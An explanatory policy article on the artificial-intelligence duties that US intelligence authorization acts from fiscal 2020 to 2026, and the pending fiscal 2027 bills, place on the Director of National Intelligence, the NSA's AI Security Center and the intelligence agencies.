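# What US intelligence authorization acts require of the Director of National Intelligence on artificial intelligence

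## How Congress gives the intelligence agencies instructions on AI

An intelligence authorization act is the law by which the US Congress, in most years, authorizes spending on intelligence and sets duties for the intelligence agencies. It covers subjects from pension funds to policy on China. Since the act for fiscal year 2020, Congress has also used it to give instructions on artificial intelligence (AI). These cover how agencies should buy and test AI systems, which systems they may not run, which officials are responsible for them, and what lawmakers want to know about AI in other countries. Many of the instructions go to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the 18 agencies and offices of the intelligence community (IC). A US fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.

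### What the Director can and cannot order

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in 2004, in a reform that followed the September 11 attacks. Until then, the head of the CIA also led the wider intelligence community but had little power over the other agencies. The DNI advises the President, sets priorities for collecting and analyzing intelligence, assembles the main intelligence budget and issues directives that apply across the community. The request for that budget for fiscal 2027 was $81.9 billion, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

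The DNI does not directly command most of the intelligence community. Nine of its 18 "elements", the statutory word for its members, belong to the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Seven more sit inside other departments, such as State, Treasury and Justice. Staff in these 16 elements answer to their own chiefs and cabinet secretaries, and the 2004 law protects those secretaries' authority over their departments. The DNI can therefore write a rule on how every element must test an AI model and press for it through the budget, but cannot tell an NSA engineer to switch a model off or fire an official who ignores the rule.

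Congress can give a duty to the DNI or to a single agency, and the choice affects both how widely the duty applies and who can carry it out. A duty on the DNI can reach all 18 elements, but its success depends on people who work for someone else. The NSA's director has the staff, budget and chain of command to carry out a duty, but only within that one agency. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* provides for an AI Security Center, which helps protect AI systems from theft and manipulation, under the NSA rather than the DNI.

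### From two committee bills to one law

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence each write a version of the intelligence authorization bill and normally publish a report explaining it. The two committees then negotiate a single text. Congressional leaders usually attach that text to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law that Congress has passed every year for decades, rather than pass it alone. The intelligence act for fiscal 2026 is one of eight divisions of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which also has divisions for the State Department and the Coast Guard. Congress included the acts for fiscal 2021 and 2022 in large appropriations laws instead.

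Because of this route, the intelligence text rarely goes through a conference committee, where the two chambers formally settle their differences and then publish a joint statement explaining what they agreed. The intelligence committees instead publish an explanatory statement, and section 6003 of the fiscal 2026 act gives it the same effect as a conference statement. Such a statement does not have the force of a statute, but lawyers treat it as strong evidence of what Congress meant, and an agency that disregards it has to face the same committees the following year.

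The committees wrote parts of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* as orders, and told the executive branch to comply with every direction in it and in the two earlier committee reports. An instruction on AI can therefore appear in any of several documents, and its wording shows how firmly the committees meant it. For example, Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the intelligence community's Chief Information Officer to identify AI systems that several agencies could reuse. In the statement, the committees "direct" that officer to consult the Defense Department too, which the act does not require. Section 6602 also requires each element of the intelligence community to track how well its AI performs. The committees give only their "view" on what this tracking should include, such as records of where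 training data came from.

The committees also prepare a classified annex, which contains a Schedule of Authorizations listing the amount for each activity. Section 6102 of the act makes those amounts law. The rest of the annex describes what the committees intend, and section 6102 does not give that text the same status. The President and the appropriations committees receive the schedule, and any senator may review the Senate committee's annex under that committee's rules. The public cannot tell how much money an act authorizes for AI at a given agency, or whether the annex contains AI directions that do not appear in any public text.

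Agencies can fail to carry out even a clear statutory duty. In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress told the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. A year later, the Senate and House intelligence committees recorded that the group did not exist and that the agencies had not responded to repeated inquiries. The committees then issued a new direction with 30 days to comply. This case did not involve AI, but the committees can enforce the AI duties by the same means. They can ask again, hold hearings, restrict money or write a stricter law.

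### Authorizing money and providing it

The spending clause in the fiscal 2026 act reads "Funds are hereby authorized to be appropriated". It gives permission for funding and sets limits, but the money itself comes from an appropriations law, which different committees write. The fiscal 2027 appropriations bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community together.

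Authorization rules are stricter for intelligence than for most of government. Under the National Security Act of 1947, agencies generally may not spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity unless Congress has specifically authorized it. When the intelligence authorization act is late, appropriators declare the funds they provide authorized until it passes, so agencies can keep operating even if the act is months behind.

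The House Intelligence Committee described its fiscal 2027 bill as "significantly increasing funding" for access to frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. If that bill became law, it would raise the amount the agencies may receive, but the appropriators would still decide how much they get.

### Kinds of mandate

Congress has several ways of telling an agency to do something about AI, and they leave very different traces.

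- A duty to set policy makes an official write rules for others to follow. Section 6702, the core AI provision of the fiscal 2023 act, gives the DNI this task for AI across the community.
- A duty to appoint an official makes somebody answerable. Section 6702 also has the head of each element pick a senior person to lead on AI. The House committee's fiscal 2027 bill would designate a Chief AI Officer for the whole community, a post that the committees already mentioned in their fiscal 2026 statement.
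- A report gives the committees a written account, usually within a fixed number of days after the act becomes law. A briefing does the same job in person and may leave nothing for the public to find. In the fiscal 2020 act Congress required a report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos or recordings made with AI.
- An audit brings in a watchdog who did not write the policy. The fiscal 2023 act had inspectors general examine how their agencies were adopting AI.
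- A prohibition rules something out. Section 6604 of the fiscal 2026 act bans the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI, on the community's systems.
- A "sense of Congress" is an opinion with no binding force. The 2026 statement contains a weaker cousin, a "sense of the Committees", which only the two panels adopted. They thought agencies should seek to evaluate an AI system's training data, data-labeling methods and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) before adopting it.

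Prohibitions and appointments are the easiest instructions to verify, at least for someone with access to the agency. Policies and reports are harder to judge, since an official can meet the deadline with a document of little substance. An old mandate may also no longer be in force, because the fiscal 2025 and 2026 acts each have a section that modifies or repeals reporting requirements.

### The acts from fiscal 2020 to 2026

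The latest act became law on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The table lists the main AI sections of each act and the officials Congress primarily addressed in them.

| Fiscal year | Public law | Became law | Main AI sections | Chiefly addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (also covers 2018 and 2019) | 116-92, Division E | December 20, 2019 | 5709, report on deepfakes; 5724, deepfakes prize competition | DNI |
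| 2021 | 116-260, Division W | December 27, 2020 | No standing AI policy section | n/a |
| 2022 | 117-103, Division X | March 15, 2022 | No standing AI policy section | n/a |
| 2023 | 117-263, Division F | December 23, 2022 | 6702, AI policies, standards and guidance | DNI |
| 2024 | 118-31, Division G | December 22, 2023 | Amendment of section 6702 | DNI |
| 2025 | 118-159, Division F | December 23, 2024 | 6504, AI Security Center | NSA |
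| 2026 | 119-60, Division F | December 18, 2025 | 6601, AI security guidance; 6602, AI development and usage; 6603, publicly available models in classified environments; 6604, DeepSeek ban | DNI's office and heads of elements |

The DNI's duties grew most in fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2026. The main AI section of the fiscal 2025 act was directed at the NSA instead. Before section 6702 of the fiscal 2023 act, Congress had mostly wanted the DNI to gather information about AI. That section made the DNI responsible for how the agencies themselves use AI, and Congress has built on it since. The 2023 text is now out of date, and the rules in force are in the amended version in the US Code, at 50 U.S.C. 3334m.

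### The fiscal 2027 bills

Congress had not completed the next act by early December 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported its bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as S. 4615 on May 20. The bill has a title of eleven sections on AI, more than any act in the table. Five would assign work to the DNI or the IC's Chief AI Officer, three to the NSA, and two to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency within the DNI's office. The last would bar certain AI models from the whole community's systems. Elsewhere, the bill would extend the year-old DeepSeek ban to products and services from any Chinese entity on three US government blacklists.

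The same bill would shrink the office that has to do much of this AI work. It would abolish the post of IC Chief Data Officer and close the Intelligence Community Innovation Unit. It would authorize $568 million for the DNI's management account, about 16 percent less than the roughly $679 million in the fiscal 2026 act, though classified additions could change the real total in either year.

The House committee approved its own bill, H.R. 9624, on July 20. It would designate a Chief AI Officer for the intelligence community, strengthen the legal basis for the NSA's AI Security Center, and expand the center's role. The Senate bill would also give the center new functions, but neither bill has become law yet.

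The defense bill that usually carries the intelligence authorization acts ran into trouble over other matters. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On July 14, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 on whether to limit debate on taking up its version, S. 4784, short of the 60 votes needed. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification.

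By December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was trying another approach. He moved to advance a shell bill, a placeholder that leaders later fill with agreed text. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) described a plan to combine the defense bill with stopgap government funding before money ran out on December 11. Thune said the defense bill was far enough along to pass if it could be attached to other legislation. However, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that House Republican leaders still preferred a separate funding bill on December 7. That article's list of measures that might join the package does not include the intelligence act, but the act could still pass as part of the defense bill, as it did the year before.

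Public reporting up to that date shows no floor vote on either intelligence bill and no negotiated text, so nobody outside the talks can tell which AI provisions will survive. If Congress does not pass the act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, both bills die and the new Congress will have to start again. Congress has left a long gap before, passing no separate intelligence act for fiscal 2018 or 2019 and covering both years in the 2020 law. Another gap would leave section 6702 in force, because it does not expire with the fiscal year.

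## Rules for adopting, buying and testing AI

Congress first addressed AI infrastructure, telling the DNI in the fiscal 2022 act to plan a shared "digital ecosystem" of common tools and computing systems on which agencies could build, test and update AI applications. It addressed the rules for using AI a year later, in section 6702 of the fiscal 2023 act, and has expanded that section twice.

### How section 6702 grew

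The original section, which ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702* reproduces, required the DNI to set policies for how agencies acquire, develop, use and maintain AI, and to review them periodically. The stated purpose was "to accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI. The policies must be consistent with the AI ethics principles of the DNI's office or "any successor guidance", so a later DNI can rewrite the principles and then revise the policies to match.

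Section 6702 also requires the DNI to guide agency heads on budgeting for AI and for the data and computing it needs. Because the DNI assembles the main intelligence budget, agencies have a practical reason to follow this guidance. Each agency's senior AI official covers purchasing, technology, hiring and finance, and these officials must meet regularly with the DNI.

This first version set no deadline and did not list the policies the DNI had to write. Congress did both in section 7513 of the fiscal 2024 act, whose text is in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7513*. The DNI had until December 22, 2024 to establish six policies, and must review or revise each of them every year:

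- a common vocabulary for AI and machine learning
- minimum guidelines for evaluating how well models perform
- minimum guidelines for tracking the other systems that an agency affects when it retrains or retires a model
- minimum requirements for the documentation that comes with AI from outside suppliers
- minimum standards for documenting artificial training data, such as synthetic data, which a computer generates
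- guidance on acquiring a model that another organization has trained and then modifying it.

Congress gave the most detail on evaluation. It suggested that the DNI specify how agencies monitor a model, when they should retrain or retire it, how they write performance targets into contracts and what auditors should receive. It also suggested rules on when to test a model against attacks that could disable it, corrupt it or expose private data. The words "such as by" introduce all these suggestions, so the DNI could leave one out and still comply.

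In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress retitled the lead officials Chief AI Officers but left their job mostly unchanged. Section 6603 of the act now requires the DNI to ensure that the policies apply "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available AI models that agencies host in classified environments. It also requires a senior official to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk", with benchmarks for nine qualities, including performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness.

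Section 6603 also states that its new provisions do not authorize intelligence officers to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". Officials therefore cannot cite these provisions as authority for such a demand, but the section does not ban the demand or affect any power they may have under other laws to make it.

Not every published version of section 6702 is up to date. The Government Publishing Office's copy of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* stops at the fiscal 2024 changes. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026) includes the later ones, and its wording matches the fiscal 2026 act.

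### Removing DeepSeek

Section 6604, titled as a prohibition, directs the DNI to write standards requiring agencies and their contractors to remove the DeepSeek application from national security systems, which include classified networks. Congress gave the DNI 60 days, until February 16, 2026, to write them. The standards must allow exceptions for research and for "national security purposes", with steps to limit the risk in each case.

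The research exception is easy to justify because analysts who study Chinese AI need to run it. The national security exception is hard to limit, since an intelligence agency could describe almost anything it does as national security. The section also covers only "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", so it does not clearly cover DeepSeek's downloadable models when an agency runs them on its own hardware without the app. The Senate's proposal to extend the ban to blacklisted Chinese entities would clearly cover those models if DeepSeek were on one of the three lists.

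### Buying software and exchanging staff

Another rule covers software purchases in general. Under section 6718 of the fiscal 2023 act, now 50 U.S.C. 3334n, an agency head must certify three things to the DNI before signing, renewing or extending a contract for an information technology or software system. The U.S. Code lists them:

- The system is the newest version available, or the agency head explains why not.
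- It is compatible with emerging technologies such as AI.
- The agency has reviewed it thoroughly, and the alternatives are not superior.

The DNI can exempt agencies where the certification may create security or operational risks. The certification does not mention accuracy or security, so it adds little protection when the product is a new AI model. The DNI must also issue guidance that encourages agencies to replace outdated systems, possibly by offering them more money.

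Agencies also need staff who can judge what a supplier tells them. The fiscal 2023 act requires the DNI to plan how to recruit and keep people who work on AI. Section 6506 of the fiscal 2025 act, part of its title on emerging technologies, strengthened the agencies' authority to exchange staff with private companies. For example, an AI developer could lend an engineer to an agency, or an agency could send an analyst to the developer. Such exchanges spread expertise, but they can create a conflict of interest if the developer wants to sell to the agency. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would add a fellowship that places intelligence employees at technology companies, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

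### A commercial model on a classified network

Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyzes foreign militaries, wants to run a commercial language model on a classified network. Its analysts would use the model to translate and summarize foreign documents.

DIA would ideally begin by testing the model in a secure computing environment. Section 6603 requires the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer to set standards for that environment, in coordination with the Chief AI Officers of the elements. The community-wide officer, or another officer the DNI designates, also sets the benchmarks. Congress required the benchmarks to cover machine translation, so DIA should have one for translating, though perhaps not for summarizing. However, section 6603 does not require DIA to run any tests or assign anyone to build the environment. A requirement to test would have to come from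 the DNI's policies.

Before signing the contract, the head of DIA gives the DNI the software certification. If the supplier updates its public model faster than the copy on the classified network, the certification may have to explain why DIA is buying an older version. DIA must also obtain the documentation that the DNI's policies require, including any on synthetic training data. Only the developer knows what it trained the model on, and it may consider this a trade secret, so DIA needs to settle disclosure in the contract.

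Section 6602 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the intelligence community's Chief Information Officer to give agencies model contract terms that cover data rights and favor products that work with those of other suppliers. The terms are "for consideration", so the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) can decline to use them. If DIA wants to train the AI model further on its own documents, the DNI's guidance on modifying other organizations' models also applies.

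Once analysts are using the model, section 6602 makes the head of DIA responsible for tracking and evaluating its performance, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. The section does not specify how often to do this or who should see the results. The DNI's guidelines could add such details, including how far translation accuracy may fall before DIA has to act. The supplier of a commercial model usually retrains it, and a new version may make different mistakes. DIA would be wise to repeat its tests after each update, although Congress did not mention this. Section 6621 separately gave DIA and five other agencies until September 14, 2026, to set up metrics for how successfully they adopt emerging technologies.

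Other agencies may want to use DIA's translation tool. The Chief Information Officer's list of reusable AI systems is due by December 18, 2026. If the tool is on that list, DIA's Chief AI Officer must adopt a policy that promotes sharing the tool's custom code and model weights. The supplier would normally own the weights of a commercial model, so DIA could share only what its contract allows.

When the model no longer performs well enough, DIA's staff have to retire it. The DNI's guidelines should set the conditions for retiring a model and require DIA to track what else depends on it, such as a search tool that uses its translations.

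### A Chief AI Officer without a statute

Parts of this process rely on a Chief AI Officer for the whole intelligence community. The fiscal 2026 act refers to the post as though it already existed, but does not create it or require the DNI to fill it. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that the post "doesn't exist in statute" and that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job. Avril Haines, the DNI under President Biden, designated an officer without a specific statute, so a later DNI could presumably do the same.

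A vacancy in the Chief AI Officer post would affect some duties more than others. Congress allowed the DNI to pick any officer to set the testing standards, so that work could continue. But it provided no substitute to set standards for the secure testing environment, so nobody would have that duty while the post was empty. The list of reusable systems could probably go ahead, because the Chief Information Officer is responsible for it and only has to coordinate with the Chief AI Officer. The DNI could fill the post in a day, but until then the committees would have no official to question about the missing standards.

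The House proposal would create a statutory officer within the DNI's office to serve as the DNI's chief adviser on AI and lead strategies for adopting it across the intelligence community, according to Federal News Network. The Senate bill would give the same officer several new duties, but its AI title does not create the post. If the final act included the Senate's duties but not the House's post, even more work would depend on a position that the DNI may leave vacant.

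### How much discretion to allow

Congress attached qualifiers to many of these duties. The DNI must apply the policies to public models "to the greatest extent possible" and revise the policies as the DNI "considers necessary", while agencies must share code "to the extent practical". Officials who do little can usually argue that they could not have done more. The qualifier on public models matters most because the House committee wants to spend significantly more on those models.

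There are good reasons for loose wording, though. If a leading developer will not reveal its training data, an absolute documentation rule would keep agencies from using its models. The 18 elements also range from the NSA to small offices in civilian departments, and a test that suits one may be excessive for another. Details in a statute also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, Congress named translation, object detection and object recognition as common uses to test, and five months later the Senate committee proposed rules for AI agents.

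Leaders in the executive branch also want agencies to move quickly. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In a June memo, President Trump pushed national security agencies to move faster on AI and directed the FBI and the DNI's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*).

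These arguments support letting agencies adopt AI before they understand every risk, but they are much weaker support for letting agencies set a rule aside without telling anyone. Congress could keep the flexible wording and require agencies to give notice each time they rely on it. The fiscal 2026 act does not require such notice, even for the DeepSeek exceptions.

### The Senate's proposals for fiscal 2027

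Section 711 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would bar AI models that have generated child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, from national security systems. The ban would apply to a model only after an agency head confirms a federal court's finding or the model's failure to meet the relevant federal standard. The agency would then have 180 days to remove the model. The agency head could instead add safeguards, let the supplier fix the problem, or waive the ban for national security or research reasons. Within seven days of a waiver, the agency head would have to send the congressional intelligence committees the justification, the approximate cost and a plan for safeguards.

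Section 703 would amend section 6702 again, mainly to address agentic AI, meaning systems that choose and carry out actions instead of only advising a person. Agencies protect secrets by clearing individuals and limiting what each can see. This is hard to do with an AI agent that works for several analysts with different clearances. The DNI would have a year to review whether the intelligence community's access controls are adequate for agents, including whether officials can trace an agent's actions to a cleared person.

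Until that review is complete, the DNI could not let any outside department use the community's information in an agentic system. The rule has no stated exception, and it could delay useful work for more than a year if the review is late. The DNI would then issue guidance on agents, and would have to consider requiring logs of what agents do and ways to reverse unauthorized actions.

The same section would have the community's Chief AI Officer review the tests each agency uses and set up a process for tracking security incidents. These incidents are compromises to an AI system's "confidentiality, integrity, or availability", such as theft, tampering or an outage. An ordinary error, such as a bad translation that misleads an analyst, would probably not count.

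Sections 702 and 706 cover AI that helps produce intelligence for lethal strikes. Under section 702, the DNI would have 60 days to assess whether existing policies address the risks, including those to civilians, and 90 days to review every workflow in which AI informs such targeting. The National Intelligence Council, the DNI's senior analysts, would study how frontier models could introduce bias or errors, and how to catch them. The DNI would then issue any new policies the DNI "considers appropriate". The section would not ban any use of AI in targeting or require a person to check the AI's output, but the DNI would have to tell Congress whether agencies require such a check.

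Section 706 would give the DNI 60 days to set a policy for labeling AI outputs that agencies use to develop intelligence for lethal targeting. Each label would identify the system, what it did and whom to contact with questions. This deadline falls a month before the one for reviewing the workflows, so the DNI might have to write the policy before knowing everywhere it applies. For other intelligence, section 703 calls only for a study of whether agencies should identify what AI has generated or materially changed.

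The bill would require the targeting label to stay visible to anyone who handles the data on an intelligence community system. Commanders who approve strikes may work on other military networks, where the bill does not require the label to stay visible.

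## Reports to Congress and assessments of foreign AI

Congress asks the intelligence agencies to report on how well they are adopting AI and what foreign governments are doing with it. The main reporting provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (2022), covers both, but most of it concerns adoption. Congress passed it in the same act as section 6702, ordering the first progress reports at the same time as the rules.

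### How well US agencies are adopting AI

The senior AI official in each element had to report first, within 180 days (by June 21, 2023). Each report had to describe the element's authorities and responsibilities for AI, explain how they fit the DNI's policies and principles, and list any resources or legal powers the element needed to adopt AI faster. The reports had to go to the intelligence committees and to the subcommittees that write the defense appropriations bills.

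Inspectors general had until December 23, 2024, to audit the agencies they oversee. They had to examine whether each agency's AI work followed the DNI's policies and what was slowing adoption. They also had to take input from the staff who handle contracts, hiring, finance and operations, and report separate results for each group. These staff matter because an agency can have a good model and still be unable to use it for lack of a contract or cleared engineers. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community also had to audit the DNI's coordination, including whether agencies share information and use common contracts.

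The audits were due one day after the DNI's deadline for the six policies that Congress added in the fiscal 2024 act, so inspectors general could hardly test agencies against any policy that the DNI finished at the deadline. Section 6721 requires only a briefing on the findings and does not provide for a second round of audits.

The DNI's own report was due by December 23, 2023, and then every year for three more years. The fourth and last is due on December 23, 2026. Each one must include:

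- each element's progress during the year, including the AI systems it adopted, its contracts with small and medium-sized technology companies, and the positions it created or filled
- new community-wide policies on adopting AI, and how well the elements complied with them
- recommendations for faster adoption in the following year
- an overview of foreign adversaries' advances in AI, and steps to keep the US government ahead of them
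- gaps in resources or authority, and other barriers to adoption
- an entry by the community's Chief Data Officer on how the organization of data affects all of these.

The DNI may add other matters and may submit the whole report in classified form.

Most of the list concerns speed. The DNI could cover every item without giving an error rate for any system or counting the systems that agencies abandoned because they did not work. The assessment of whether agencies comply with the rules is probably the most valuable part, but the DNI wrote those rules and relies on the agencies for much of the evidence.

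Section 6621 of the fiscal 2026 act requires six agencies to measure the adoption, integration and "operational impact" of emerging technologies. They are the DNI's office, the CIA, the NSA, the DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. By December 18, 2026, the head of each must brief the intelligence and appropriations committees on the agency's metrics, its success in meeting them and any changes in law it recommends.

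Each agency can choose its own metrics, though, and only has to measure success for the agency as a whole. If the CIA counts the analysts who use a tool and the NSA counts the hours a tool saves, the committees cannot compare their results. An agency could also hide a failed AI project by combining its results with better ones from other technologies.

Congress often repeals old reporting requirements, but it has not changed section 6721. The repeals in the fiscal 2025 act (section 6901) and the fiscal 2026 act (section 6801) do not include it, and section 616 of the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would not change it. Section 6801 ended the briefings on microelectronics for AI that the fiscal 2024 act had required, and repealed a fiscal 2022 provision on trends in technologies of strategic importance to the United States.

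The Senate bill would not renew the DNI's annual report, so the committees would lose their regular overview of AI adoption after December 2026. The bill would also abolish the Chief Data Officer, who must contribute to the report, but this would affect the report only if the last one were late.

Section 705 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would require the DNI to send Congress a narrower report every 180 days until October 2032, covering "novel" uses of AI that any element of the intelligence community was considering for the following year. A use would count as novel if it was missing from the element's inventory of AI uses, broke a restriction in that inventory, or was "high-impact" under executive branch policy. The DNI would have to describe the risks, the tests completed, the tests still needed and whether the elements could pay for them.

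This would be more useful than another annual review because the committees could object before an agency committed to a use. But an agency could still plan and deploy a new use between reports. Because AI changes quickly, the committees would do better to require notice of each high-impact use before it starts.

### What foreign governments are doing with AI

Congress's first requests were about deepfakes. Besides the report on foreign governments' use of them, the fiscal 2020 act required the DNI to notify the intelligence committees of credible evidence that a foreign actor was aiming deepfakes at US elections. A notification can be more useful than a report because a fake video may do harm within days. The act also set up a prize competition for technology that detects deepfakes.

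In the fiscal 2021 act, Congress asked the DNI to assess trends in AI, microchips and semiconductors. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models, so a country's access to chips is a good indicator of how capable its AI can become.

Since then, the regular source of information on foreign AI has been the overview in the DNI's annual report under section 6721. Congress did not specify which countries the overview must cover or in how much detail, so the DNI could comply with a few pages.

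Section 6623 of the fiscal 2026 act gave the DNI until February 16, 2026, to write a strategy for collecting, analyzing and distributing foreign intelligence on "critical and emerging technologies". The strategy must also cover sharing that intelligence with departments that handle matters such as export controls, research and public health. The DNI then had 30 days to send Congress a copy. The section does not mention AI, but leaving it out of the strategy would be hard to defend.

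In the same act, Congress asked for more on biotechnology than on AI. It ordered a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's most authoritative type of assessment, on China's advances in biotechnology. The DNI may include other sectors that seem related, but Congress did not order an estimate on Chinese AI, which is strange given how much lawmakers worry about competition with China in AI.

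### The AI Security Center

Foreign governments can also attack or steal American AI, and Congress gave the NSA most of the work of protecting it. Section 6504 of the fiscal 2025 act gave the agency's director 90 days to establish an AI Security Center within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA unit that works with private companies. The center develops guidance on defending against "counter-artificial intelligence" and promotes secure use of AI among defense contractors and managers of national security systems. The director can give it other functions.

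Congress defined counter-artificial intelligence as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning how to manipulate it, in order to subvert the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an adjacent one. For example, an attacker might breach a model's confidentiality by sending it thousands of questions and using the answers to build a copy. Painting a pattern on a tank so that image-recognition software missed it would undermine the software's integrity. Flooding a system with requests until it stopped working would affect its availability. The definition does not cover hostile uses of AI that attack people rather than an AI system, such as a deepfake that deceives voters.

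The NSA director may close the center starting December 23, 2027, three years after the act became law. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the intelligence committees a report explaining why. This would give the committees time to object or change the law, but the director would not need their consent.

In section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act, Congress also told the center to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, as well as the parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary most, and recommend ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. The agency may work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and may provide them with computing power.

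The guidance has no deadline, and companies do not have to follow it. Section 6601 requires the NSA to "publish" it but lets the agency classify it and choose who receives it. Details of foreign hacking methods may need to stay secret, but a small AI developer without cleared staff could not read a classified version, and its models may be easier to steal than a large company's.

Congress did not explain in either act why it chose the NSA. The most likely reason is the NSA's technical knowledge of foreign hackers, which the DNI's office cannot match. The NSA had also announced a center of this kind in 2023. However, companies may hesitate to show the NSA the weaknesses in their systems because the agency also breaks into foreign systems.

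### The fiscal 2027 proposals on foreign threats

Section 701 of the Senate bill would start a three-year pilot program in which the AI Security Center shares intelligence with AI companies. The center could warn a developer that a foreign government was copying its model, sabotaging its training data or using its products to plan cyberattacks. Companies could use the intelligence only to counter such activity, and information they gave the government in return would be exempt from public disclosure.

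The program would include only developers that supply AI services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, leaving out others that foreign spies could also target. In its report on the bill, the Senate Intelligence Committee also directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the DNI's office, to create a strategy for briefing AI developers, including academic and nonprofit researchers. The strategy would fill much of the gap, but companies could end up with two sets of government contacts for the same threats.

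Section 704 would have the AI Security Center provide a subsidized, secure test-bed where outside researchers could study the security of AI models. Researchers could test a model before its release if the developer consented. The NSA could restrict their publications only to protect classified or proprietary information.

Section 704 has two drafting problems. It renumbers the 2025 provision without accounting for the guidance on theft that Congress added, which would leave two paragraphs with the same number. It also directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

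The House bill would give the center a firmer legal basis, which would matter most if the final text also removed the NSA director's power to close it. The House Intelligence Committee says the bill would also strengthen requirements to share information on AI threats and safety.

Sections 707 and 708 would assign research to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). Under section 707, IARPA would study how the agencies' own use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict, for example if software mistook a routine missile exercise for preparations to attack and officials had no time to check. Researchers would simulate such scenarios and look for safeguards. Under section 708, they would examine what happens when a hostile AI system interacts directly with the agencies' AI, including by running tests with frontier models in isolated environments.

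Both questions deserve serious research, but the timetable is short. The agency would have to begin within 90 days of the bill becoming law and brief the intelligence committees within 180 days, which leaves about three months for each project if it starts at the deadline. Neither project would start unless Congress provided the money.

Section 709 could affect far more people outside government. The DNI would have to give the President and the intelligence committees a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology or the United States joined an AI agreement with a foreign government. The section covers model weights, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Each assessment would address ten subjects, including the buyer country's export controls, its ties to China and Russia, and the likely uses of the technology.

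The committee argued that a single export decision could weaken US military and intelligence advantages for years. It knew of no formal mechanism to ensure that the President and Congress received an assessment of these effects before such a decision. This is a strong argument for assessing a large sale of chips to a country with close ties to China. But section 709 has no minimum size and no exception for allies, so a license for one machine would require the same ten-part analysis. The section also does not clearly forbid Commerce from issuing a license if the assessment is late. A threshold based on computing power would let the DNI's analysts concentrate on larger sales.

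Section 710 would give the NSA director 90 days to evaluate whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can handle flaws in AI systems, including ways around a model's safety measures. In that process, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell a vendor about a security flaw or keep it secret so that the government can exploit it. The director would also brief the committees on how many flaws AI systems are finding in other software, and whether this changes the case for disclosure. It probably strengthens that case, because a secret flaw is less useful if a rival's AI is likely to find it soon.

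### Oversight and paperwork

The argument for these reports is that outsiders such as journalists and researchers can test a public chatbot but cannot examine an AI system on a classified network. Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said the committee had a "heightened responsibility" for oversight because the agencies' work is concealed. Senator Michael Bennet wrote in the Senate report that Congress has constitutional authority to direct the production of intelligence for its own oversight. A fixed deadline also helps because officials must report even when the news is bad.

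Section 616 of the Senate bill would end reports or briefings under 18 existing provisions, which the Senate Intelligence Committee described as "unnecessary, outdated, or duplicative". But seven of the eleven sections in the bill's AI title would create new ones, while the bill would also shrink the DNI's office. Writing these reports may take staff away from testing models or drafting policies.

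Members of Congress may also be able to read about a secret program but do little about it. Senator Ron Wyden proposed two amendments to the Senate bill's classified annex because of concerns about certain intelligence activities. The chairman ruled that he had missed the committee's deadline, and the committee set aside his appeal by 9 votes to 8. Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill, partly because the committee had not debated those activities. They did not identify the activities, so the public cannot tell whether AI was involved.

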